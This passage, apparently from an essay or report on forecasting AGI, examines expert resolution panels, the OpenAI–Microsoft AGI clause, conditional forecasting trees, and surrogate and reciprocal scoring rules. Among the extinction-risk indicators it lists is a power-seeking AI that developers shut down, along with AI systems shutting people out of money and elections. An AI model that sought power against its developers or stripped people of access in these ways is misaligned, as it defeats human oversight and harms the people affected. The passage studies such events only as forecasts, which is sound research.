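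At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and others probably did too, since it ran to more than three pages. No formula can therefore safely convert the 23% into a probability. The forced choice also complicates the result, because a panellist who thinks AI has fallen short even of the slow scenario still has to choose "slow" as the closest match.

Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, defended asking experts to predict the panel's opinion. He imagined a stubborn expert who would call any future "rapid", and argued that asking him what his colleagues will say produces a more useful answer that researchers can score. The critics replied that researchers can't use one number to separate what someone believes about AI from what they believe about the panel. They suggested also asking for the probability of rapid progress, without scoring it. Asking both questions seems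 clearly better, since the second would take the experts only a few more minutes.

The spring 2026 question about AGI was clearer. Experts estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability was 80%. The median date was 2050, assuming a yes vote at some point. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of a yes vote by 2050 (half of 80%). If the probability rises steadily between the dates the experts gave, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

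The definition may also cause disputes. The main text requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. A system could easily meet the first standard years before the second. The criteria also compare machines with people's performance in 2025, which panellists in 2050 would have to remember or look up. The monthly surveys are due to run only through 2028, so someone would have to extend or revive the panel.

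### Who judges, and for how much

Anyone who chooses the judges can influence the verdict. Murphy and colleagues compared their volunteers with the people they had invited. About 28% of the volunteers had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% of the volunteers worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, the panel's forecasts barely changed.

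A vote could be more sensitive to the panel's makeup than an average. Suppose 80% of the panellists with ties to effective altruism say that AGI exists, and 40% of the others agree. With the first group at 28% of the panel, the result is 51% and the question resolves Yes. With that group at 14%, the result is 46% and it resolves No. The organisers should therefore say in advance whether they will count all votes equally or weight them.

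Lagerros and Goldhaber addressed the selection problem by accepting any number of qualified members and drawing the voters at random for each case. Nobody could then pick five sympathetic judges or know whom to lobby. But a small random panel can easily disagree with the majority of the pool. If 60% of the pool would vote yes, a random panel of five will vote no 32% of the time. With 51 judges, this falls to about 7%.

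Larger panels cost more. LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey, so 250 experts would cost about $42,000, or at least $7,000 per question. Metaculus' *Question Writing* normally allows about 15 minutes of an administrator's time. AI models could judge far more cheaply than experts, though somebody would still have to check their judgments. A platform can also save money by calling in people only to settle disputes.

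The administrators of Metaculus's 20/20 Insight contest promised that, if a result was contested, they would consult at least three independent people who knew neither the organisers' hypotheses nor who had made which forecasts. The question about the tied US Senate came from this contest, but its wording was clear, and outside advice is most useful when the wording is unclear. A sensible instruction for such judges is to choose the reading closest to what the question's author wanted to know, but to follow clear wording even if the result seems silly.

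Blinding judges in this way protects against favouritism towards a forecaster. It does less to guard against a judge's own interests, since someone who works at an AI company will usually recognise that company's product. Some LEAP panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, which is honest but removes the people who know most about the answer. To rule on whether a secretive lab has built a certain system, the panel may have to choose between a well-informed employee and an independent outsider who has only public information.

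Judges who also made forecasts have another conflict of interest, because they can vote for the outcome they predicted. On a panel of five, one vote decides the case whenever the other four split evenly, which happens three times in eight if they vote at random. On a panel of 251, the chance is about one in twenty. A large panel is quite safe from one dishonest member, but a group that agreed on its votes could still change a close result. Choosing the voters late and at random would make such an agreement harder to arrange.

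If judges are paid for agreeing with the majority to encourage them to be careful, a judge who privately thinks the answer is no but expects the others to say yes can expect to earn more by voting yes. David Manheim, who worked on the dictionary after its launch, pointed out that this kind of payment invites collusion. Judges can collude without speaking to one another by all voting the way the headlines suggest.

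Over decades, the hardest problem is that standards change. People get used to what machines can do, so a panel in 2045 might demand much more of "human-level" AI than a panel in 2025. Suppose stricter judges would say yes only 60% of the time when the event has occurred and 5% of the time when it has not. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the event should then give about a 55% chance that the panel says yes, compared with 83% for the judges in the earlier example, even though the forecaster expects the same technical progress in both cases.

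Written precedents are the best available protection against judges changing the standard over time. A panel could rule on a few existing systems when the question opens and explain each decision. Later judges would then have to say why a new system was better or worse than those. Precedents can preserve a mistake, but forecasters can at least read it and take it into account.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

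Most questions about AGI decide only points or small bets, but for several years a very large business agreement depended on when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to sell OpenAI's technology, which would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

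OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is reasonable as a statement of purpose, but as a contract term it would leave lawyers arguing about whether to count "most" work by hours, wages or number of tasks, and about how much human supervision an autonomous system may have.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported a much more concrete test. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The agreement itself was not public.

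Profits are much easier to measure than intelligence, but the reported test was about the *ability* to generate them, so somebody would still have had to judge whether a system could earn $100 billion before it had done so. The test also fits the ordinary meaning of AGI badly. A very popular chatbot with advertisements might pass, and a machine that could do every job might fail if competitors sold equally good machines at cost. This may have been acceptable to investors, who mainly wanted to know when they would be paid.

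The companies then agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Several terms of their deal depended on the result. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI did not say who would be on the panel, who would choose the members, what definition they would use, or whether either company could appeal.

In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement did not include the definition, which could have been the profit test, the charter's wording or something else.

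Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of revenue | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technological progress; Microsoft stops paying OpenAI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
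| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

The October terms gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in at least part of the verdict, because a verified declaration would have ended the revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods. Any panel would have faced pressure that volunteers on a forecasting council never face, and its independence would have depended on details the companies did not publish.

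The April announcement says that OpenAI's payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both take this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. That is a natural reading for the payments, which now have a final year and a cap. But the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so it does not show that the companies removed every reference to them from the contract. It also doesn't cite doubts about the panel. OpenAI said it made the change because of the rapid pace of innovation and to make the partnership simpler and more predictable.

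In September 2026, OpenAI greeted GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." By then, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether any experts agreed that AGI had arrived.

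## Conditional questions and early indicators

OpenAI and Microsoft removed part of their problem by replacing AGI with a calendar date. Forecasters want to forecast AGI itself, so they can't replace it, but they can tie it to nearer events that are easier to check. A *conditional question* asks how likely something is if a stated condition is met, and a forecast on it is scored only if the condition is met.

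Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that joins two such questions. Forecasters estimate the chance of one event, the "child", first assuming that another event, the "parent", happens and then assuming that it doesn't. In the announcement's example, the parent was Microsoft's Bing reaching 5% of the search market by March 2024. The child was the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, falling below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the child event a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

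When the parent question resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happened. If Bing had missed 5% and Alphabet had fallen anyway, the 44% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.31 and the 56% forecast would not have been scored. The answer to the child question can also be a number or a date, according to *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions*, so a forecaster could give one date for human-level AI if AI reaches some milestone and a later date if it doesn't.

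### What a grader can score in 2030

Suppose somebody publishes a list of 100 software projects and asks whether a single AI system will complete at least 80 of them without help by the end of 2030. A forecaster gives this a 50% chance. They give human-level AI by 2045 a 90% chance if a system succeeds and a 40% chance if none does, which makes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% overall. A second forecaster also gives human-level AI by 2045 a 65% chance, but for different reasons.

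| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI meets the threshold by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| Human-level AI by 2045 if it does | 90% | 70% |
| Human-level AI by 2045 if it doesn't | 40% | 60% |
| Human-level AI by 2045, overall | 65% | 65% |

An ordinary question about 2045 would never reveal that these two people disagree, and Metaculus gives this as a reason for using conditional pairs.

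A grader can score the threshold forecast at the end of 2030. We can't judge the forecaster's skill from that score, because a forecast of 50% scores the same whether or not the threshold is reached. But a forecaster who gives probabilities further from 50% on many thresholds will build up a track record.

The grader can also check whether the forecasters change their minds as they promised. If AI meets the threshold, the first should now say about 90% and the second about 70%. These numbers are approximate because the forecasters will have learned other things since 2026. If a forecaster reasons well, the effects of that other news should cancel out on average, so over many such promises the later forecasts should average out to the promised ones. With only one promise, the grader can't tell whether a forecaster who stays at 65% has had some bad news about AI or never meant the 90%.

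Keeping the promise is evidence of consistency, not accuracy. A forecaster who promises 99% for silly reasons and then says 99% passes the test. Nobody can score the 90% or the 40% in 2030. Only one of them can ever be scored, in 2045, and only if people can then agree on whether human-level AI has arrived. A grader could instead reward forecasters for predicting what other people will say in 2030, but that creates other problems.

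### Measuring how much an indicator would tell us

The threshold matters far more to the first forecaster than to the second. The usual measure of this is the *value of information*, the uncertainty a person expects to lose by learning the answer. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when a person is sure. If the indicator has probability q, and the forecast will move from p to p₁ if it occurs or to p₀ if it doesn't, the value of information is H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀).

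The first forecaster starts with 0.934 bits of uncertainty and expects the threshold to reduce it to 0.720, a drop of 0.214 bits, or 23%. The second forecaster expects a drop of less than 1%. The percentage is more useful than the number of bits when forecasters start with very different amounts of uncertainty, because someone who is already almost sure has little uncertainty to lose.

An unlikely indicator usually scores badly on this measure even if it would change a person's mind completely.

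### The conditional-trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for early signs that AI will cause human extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) define the "ultimate question" as whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks, whom they found through their funders and contacts, and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10%, while the median expert in an earlier tournament had said 3%.

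Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named an event that might happen by about 2030, was at least 10% likely, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewer asked what the new probability would be, then moved on to a second event around 2050 and a third around 2070. The result was a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event changes the odds of what comes after it. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

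A team of question writers then turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One expert's sign of danger was the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The writers turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. If he was unavailable, a panel would decide. The answer is easy to check, but forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's judgment as well as the progress of AI.

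Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a much shorter list. Eleven experts, all worried about AI, answered random parts of the list, so only four to six rated each question. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%. The percentages below are shares of each person's uncertainty about extinction, averaged over the group.

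| Event and date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds badly (2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
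| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| High spending on AI, with alignment still hard and politicians inattentive (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A computer wins Kurzweil's bet with Kapor (2030) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last row is one of ten popular questions that the institute took from Metaculus and Manifold for comparison. The experts gave Kurzweil a 57% chance of winning, but thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from the result. Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in full were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but there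 were so few raters that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The factor of nine depends heavily on one superforecaster. This person gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out of money and elections by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Learning the answer would, on average, remove 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction. Without this person's response, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions due by 2030 would be about six times as informative as the popular ones.

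The comparison also favours the interviews because most of the interview questions had already done well in a round of quick ratings, while the institute chose the platform questions for their popularity. A fairer test would have put the platforms' several hundred AI questions through the same ratings. McCaslin and colleagues say that platforms don't try to find informative questions, so it isn't surprising that people who did try found better ones. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, so the ranking in the table is much less certain than the finding that interviews helped.

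### Measuring it from what people do

The institute's ratings rest on what people say would change their minds, whereas Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured actual changes. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had eight AI models each propose a smaller question, due within a particular 30-day period, whose answer should affect the larger one. They then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the smaller question resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

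The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed questions that moved the market by 0.016 bits on average. Picking an hour at random would have scored 0.007 bits, and picking the hour with the largest move in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Five of the eight models were not clearly better than random timing. But when Dai and colleagues gave separate AI forecasters the answers to Claude's questions, their average Brier score on the larger questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176, so the nearer events carried some information about the later ones.

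Small differences in wording greatly changed how much a question's answer moved a market. One market was on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the news into account, and moved it by 0.002 bits.

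This method still can't reliably score a single indicator. We can see what the market did after the arrests, but not what it would have done if the period had ended with no arrests, and other news may have moved the price in the same 24 hours. Dai and colleagues therefore report only averages over many questions. The method would also be hard to use for forecasts about AI in 2045, because their larger questions all resolved within months.

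### Question clusters

One indicator can mislead, so some forecasters use several. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write "clusters of questions" that show early which of several imagined futures is arriving. Together, the answers have to capture the vague outcome that people care about, but no single answer has to.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with four of its best indicators, which concerned a million deaths, the shutting-out of citizens, power-seeking AI and pathogens. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and the risk of extinction if that set occurred. Their estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its level at the time if all four answers were yes, and 0.3 times that level if all four were no. When the last question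 comes due in 2050, someone will be able to look up the set that occurred and see how much the superforecasters had expected their estimate to change.

Chevalier, who works at Metaculus, describes another version called a forecasting index. To answer "Will we achieve AGI by 2040?", the platform would gather many precise questions about that year, give each a weight, and combine them into one number. The component questions and the calculation would be public, but the weights would take the place of a definition of AGI. If robotics had half the weight, an AI that does every office job perfectly might score 50 out of 100. If robotics had a tenth of the weight, the same AI might score 90.

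The questions in a cluster also need to differ enough from one another, or one mistake counts many times, as it did in Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality.

### Conditions that never happen

The superforecasters' top indicator was a million deaths followed by a weak response. They gave it a 6% chance, which implies a 94% chance that nobody will ever score their forecast for the world after such a disaster. Forecasters also have less reason to think hard about a question that is unlikely to be scored. A conditional forecast that is 20 points off adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score if the condition is met, but with a 6% chance of that, the expected penalty is only 0.0024.

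People find these forecasts difficult even when they try. Many superforecasters at first contradicted themselves. Someone who gives human-level AI a 65% chance overall, for example, can't also give AI a 90% chance of meeting the threshold and human-level AI an 80% chance if it does, because those two numbers alone imply an overall chance of at least 72%. The institute's survey software caught such mistakes and prompted people to revise, but it couldn't catch bad guesses that were consistent.

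### Warning signs and causes

Metaculus says that a good conditional pair may link two events because one causes the other or because something else causes both. Either kind of link is enough for a warning sign, but someone who reads the pair as advice may wrongly assume that changing one event would change the other.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI accident, and governments restrict large training runs with 80% probability if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Suppose also that restrictions always halve the risk of catastrophe, from 10% to 5% after an accident and from 1% to 0.5% otherwise. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 3.5% risk with restrictions and about 1.5% without them. The risk is higher with restrictions because governments mostly impose them after an accident, but a minister who saw only those two numbers would conclude that restrictions more than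 double the danger.

Chevalier says the main challenge in using these pairs for decisions is finding ones without this defect. One of his suggestions is to ask forecasters directly how much a policy would change an outcome. This is what a minister wants to know, but nobody can score the answers.

The same event can even lead different people to revise their forecasts in opposite directions. The experts thought that having no capable, aligned AI by 2070 would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction slightly less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of such AI to mean there would probably be no AGI of any kind. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the two groups were picturing different worlds in which the question resolves yes.

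### When the indicator stops indicating

An indicator chosen in 2026 may mean something else by 2030. If developers train their models on the 100 software projects, or on thousands of similar ones, AI could meet the threshold without being much closer to human-level ability. The first forecaster might then say 60% instead of the promised 90%. A grader would have to decide whether the forecaster had good reason to discount the test or was making an excuse, and forecasters who have publicly doubted AI for years can always find something wrong with the test. It would help if forecasters wrote down in advance what would make them disregard it.

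Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the indicators. Between the institute's main survey in July 2023 and its survey of the sixteen combinations in early 2024, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, although no indicator had come due. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause was either the news in those months or thinking through the combinations.

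They propose to survey the participants again from 2030, when the first questions resolve, and compare the new forecasts with the ones participants said they would make. This would be one of the few real tests of whether long-range conditional forecasts are meaningful. But a fourfold drift is larger than the change most indicators were supposed to produce, so eight people will probably be too few to show whether the indicators had any effect. The institute has also put the ultimate question and four of its indicators on the public platform Metaculus, with a conditional pair for each indicator (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). A larger group there could give a clearer answer.

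### "Five years after AGI"

All this assumes that people can tell whether the condition was met, which is doubtful for the 33 questions in Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024). Some of the questions also have outcomes as vague as their condition. For example, 44 forecasters gave an 11% chance of a yes to *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024), and 59 gave a 6% chance to *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024).

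A conditional question can be hard to score even when its outcome is precise, because its condition may be vague. One question asks for the US employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI arrives. The government publishes that ratio every month, so the only thing left to argue about is which month to use. If AGI arrived when OpenAI announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, the month is September 2031. On Metaculus's own definition, which includes assembling a model car, the median forecast in early December 2026 implies April 2035. If a panel of experts first agrees that AGI exists in 2050, the month falls in 2055. In a Metaculus listing from July 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the ratio ran from 17.7% to 55.6%. Some of that spread must be uncertainty about jobs, but some may come from forecasters imagining different kinds of AGI.

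The score can depend entirely on the date. Suppose no AI company has an army in 2031 but one does by 2055. The 6% forecast then has a Brier score of 0.004 if the deadline is 2031 and 0.88 if it is 2055, even if everyone agrees on what a military power is.

The schedule is another problem. Metaculus lists these questions as due to resolve on 1 January 2036, which leaves five years after AGI only if it arrives by the start of 2031. A copy of the platform's AGI question that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032. Forecasters who trusted that median should have expected the deadline to come too early, though Metaculus may move it.

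Most questions in the series are also conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction. One exception is will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, to which 142 forecasters gave 2%. If the answer is yes, nobody will be around to score it, so a forecaster who cares only about points should answer 0% whatever they believe. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the series, advises readers to examine the forecasters' reasoning on long-term questions before giving the numbers much weight. Its author put the chance of doom at around 60%, which is far higher than 2%, though doom is a broader and less precise idea than extinction within five years.

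### What defenders say

Some defenders of conditional forecasts think scoring is the wrong test. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that conditional forecasts are most useful where a market can't settle on a good forecast, as with very distant questions, because they make people's fuzzy ideas easier to inspect. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* adds that correcting someone else's model is easier than building one. A reader can take another person's list of important events, enter their own probabilities, and see the result.

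This is a good defence of the two forecasters in the table. They agree about the software projects but disagree about what success would imply, which they can debate now instead of waiting until 2045. But this defence works only if they mean the same thing by "human-level AI". If the first is thinking of office work and the second also includes physical work such as plumbing, the gap between 90% and 70% may only reflect their different definitions.

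Other defenders care more about track records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can measure forecasters' calibration on AGI itself. It proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away to learn whether machine learning researchers, superforecasters or prediction markets do best. Whichever did best would then get more weight on distant questions. The paper says that extending these methods to long horizons is still an unsolved problem.

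There is little evidence that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover no more than two years. They cite one study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of questions, but did much worse than they had at short range. A forecaster who has been right about twenty AI milestones in a row has therefore earned some trust for the 90%, but probably much less than for the twenty-first milestone.

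## Scoring rules for disputed or unknown outcomes

Some researchers have looked for ways to score the distant forecast itself instead of relying on the forecaster's record on nearer questions. Some of their rules let an outcome count as partly true, and some correct for judges' mistakes. Others ignore the outcome and compare forecasters with one another, which gives a score decades sooner but may reward people for agreeing when they are all wrong.

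### Outcomes that are partly true

The simplest change is to let the outcome y be any number from 0 to 1, as some platforms already do, and keep the Brier formula, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability. If a grader calls "human-level AI by 2045" half true, a forecast of 70% scores 0.04, compared with 0.09 if the grader calls it true and 0.49 if false.

A forecaster doesn't know y in advance but can have an expected value for it, m. The expected penalty for stating p is (p − m)² plus the variance of y. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the best forecast is m. When y can only be 0 or 1, m is the probability of a yes, and the penalty is the ordinary Brier score.

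A forecast of 0.7 can now mean two different things. One forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that human-level AI will clearly have arrived by 2045 and a 30% chance that it clearly won't have. Another is certain that the claim will be 70% true, because machines will do most of what people mean by the term and fail at the rest. Although they expect very different outcomes, both should forecast 0.7, and they will get the same score whatever happens.

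A grader can ask for the probabilities that a claim will turn out "clearly true", "partly true" and "clearly false", then add up the three squared errors, so that a lower score is better. This separates a forecaster who gives 70% to "clearly true" and 30% to "clearly false" from one who gives 100% to "partly true". If the claim turns out partly true, the first scores 1.58 and the second scores 0. If it turns out clearly true, they score 0.18 and 2. Someone still has to decide where "partly true" begins.

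Fractional outcomes also inflate the scores of forecasters with no opinion, because anyone who answers 50% to everything gets a perfect score on every claim the grader calls half true.

Graders can avoid treating a forecast as partly true without changing the ranking of forecasters. They can score the forecast separately under each reading of "human-level AI" and average the results, weighting each reading by how reasonable it seems. If the forecast probability is p and the readings that came true have a total weight of y, the average is (p − y)² + y(1 − y), where lower is better and the second term is the same for everyone. When y is 0.5, a 70% forecast scores 0.29 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. When y is 0.8, they score 0.17 and 0.25, so the choice of weights can change which forecast scores better.

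Philosophers have worked out some of the theory behind this. In 1998 Jim Joyce argued that beliefs that break the rules of probability are needlessly inaccurate. For example, if someone gives a 60% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2045 and a 60% chance that it won't, the two Brier scores add up to 0.52 whichever is true. Giving 50% to both would have produced a better total of 0.50. *Gradational Accuracy and Nonclassical Semantics* (Williams 2012) showed that arguments like Joyce's also work for many kinds of truth value besides true and false. In the example, giving 50% to both is still better by 0.02 if the first claim is 0.3 true and the second 0.7 true, or with any other split that adds up to 1. A rational person's confidence in a claim should be a weighted average of the truth values it might have, and m is such an average.

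The theory doesn't settle which truth values to use. Vague statements are one of the usual reasons for doubting classical logic, as Williams (2013) notes in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, and several alternatives have been proposed. A grader who thinks that borderline claims are neither true nor false might score both "it has arrived" and "it hasn't arrived" as 0. A forecaster who was sure of a borderline result should then give 0% to both. If the grader instead counts both claims as half true, the same forecaster should give 50% to each. Because the best forecast depends partly on the grader's choice of truth values, the grader should publish that choice before forecasting starts.

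### Correcting for judges who make mistakes

Forecasters do best by allowing for judges' mistakes, as with the panel that says yes to 90% of the events that occur and 20% of those that don't. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a rule that removes the reason to adjust. (Wang joined them as an author of the 2020 version.) Let e₁ be the chance that the judges wrongly say no and e₀ the chance that they wrongly say yes. With the Brier score, the rule is:

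- If the judges say yes, the score is [(1 − e₀)(1 − p)² − e₁p²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).
- If the judges say no, the score is [(1 − e₁)p² − e₀(1 − p)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

To check it, suppose the event occurred. The judges then say yes with probability 1 − e₁ and no with probability e₁. When we multiply each score by its probability and add the results, the p² terms cancel, leaving (1 − p)² times [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁). That fraction equals 1, so the expected score is (1 − p)², the same as a perfect judge would have given. The same steps give p² if the event didn't occur.

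Here are the results for a forecast of 90% and the judges described above.

| | Score if judges say yes | Score if judges say no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurred | −0.10 (90% of the time) | 1.04 (10%) | 0.01 |
| Event did not occur | −0.10 (20%) | 1.04 (80%) | 0.81 |

A surrogate score can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a real Brier score, so only the average over many questions is useful. The problem is worse when judges are inaccurate. If they say yes 60% of the time when the event has occurred and 45% of the time when it hasn't, the gap between the two possible surrogate scores grows from 1.14 to 5.33, and a grader needs dozens of times as many questions for an equally reliable average.

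The error rates also have to be right. Suppose an organiser in 2026 writes rules that assume judges will miss 10% of real events and wrongly say yes to 20% of others, but the judges of 2045 are stricter and say yes to only 60% of real events and 5% of others. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the event and foresees this should say 49% with the correction and 55% without it, so the correction moves the best forecast further from 90%. A smaller mistake does less harm. If the judges miss 15% of real events instead of 10%, the best forecast is 84% with the correction and 79% without it.

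Liu and Chen show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any of the true answers. Several people judge each of many questions, and the organiser counts how often one randomly chosen judge says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. If 60% of the events occurred and the judges have the error rates in the table, the three figures will be about 62%, 50% and 44%. The organiser can work backwards from these figures to the error rates, but only by knowing whether more than half of the events occurred. Otherwise, the organiser could not tell good judges from judges who always said the opposite of what they thought.

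This works only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If they all believe the same misleading headline, they will always agree, and the method will estimate their error rate as zero. Still, when Liu and Chen tested their scores on seven sets of human judgments and on data from a forecasting competition, the scores came close to those based on the true answers. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using surrogate scores for forecasts of whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The paper makes only limited claims about having found the best experts, because the true answers weren't available.

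Surrogate scoring rewards truth, so it could suit a large set of factual questions about AI, such as whether robots had completed certain tasks. It is much less suited to "Human-level AI by 2045", because that is a single question and judges of such a vague term may have no meaningful error rate to correct.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring does not use the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person for being close to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose answers won't be known soon, if ever, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

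Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may settle on a careless answer. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, they have to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this kind of agreement in terms of a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

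Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes would soon be known. In early June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. A second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The table's unit is the spread of errors in the lottery group, and a more negative number means greater accuracy.

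| Group | People | Central forecast | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal group did as well on the central forecasts as the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the lottery group (p = 0.001). When people also had to say how uncertain they were, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore got people to make an effort, with little loss of accuracy.

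However, the superforecasters they were trying to match were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Matching them was a sensible way to aim at the truth because somebody was going to check the superforecasters' answers within weeks. The experiment doesn't test a question about 2045, where both groups would be guessing the answers of people whose forecasts nobody will check for decades.

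A second study came closer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters spent two weeks predicting American COVID deaths, first with no sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Their bonuses depended on matching the other team's median. Although the teams could not communicate, their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement).

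Karger and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers, but the baseline forecasts show that stable answers can be wrong. The forecasters' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 for 2021 by the end of September. The 2020 miss was not extreme, since the reported figure was near the 75th percentile of the forecasters' range. But forecasters who privately expected far more deaths in 2021 would have lost money by saying so.

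In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. The seven put the average difference at about 15%.

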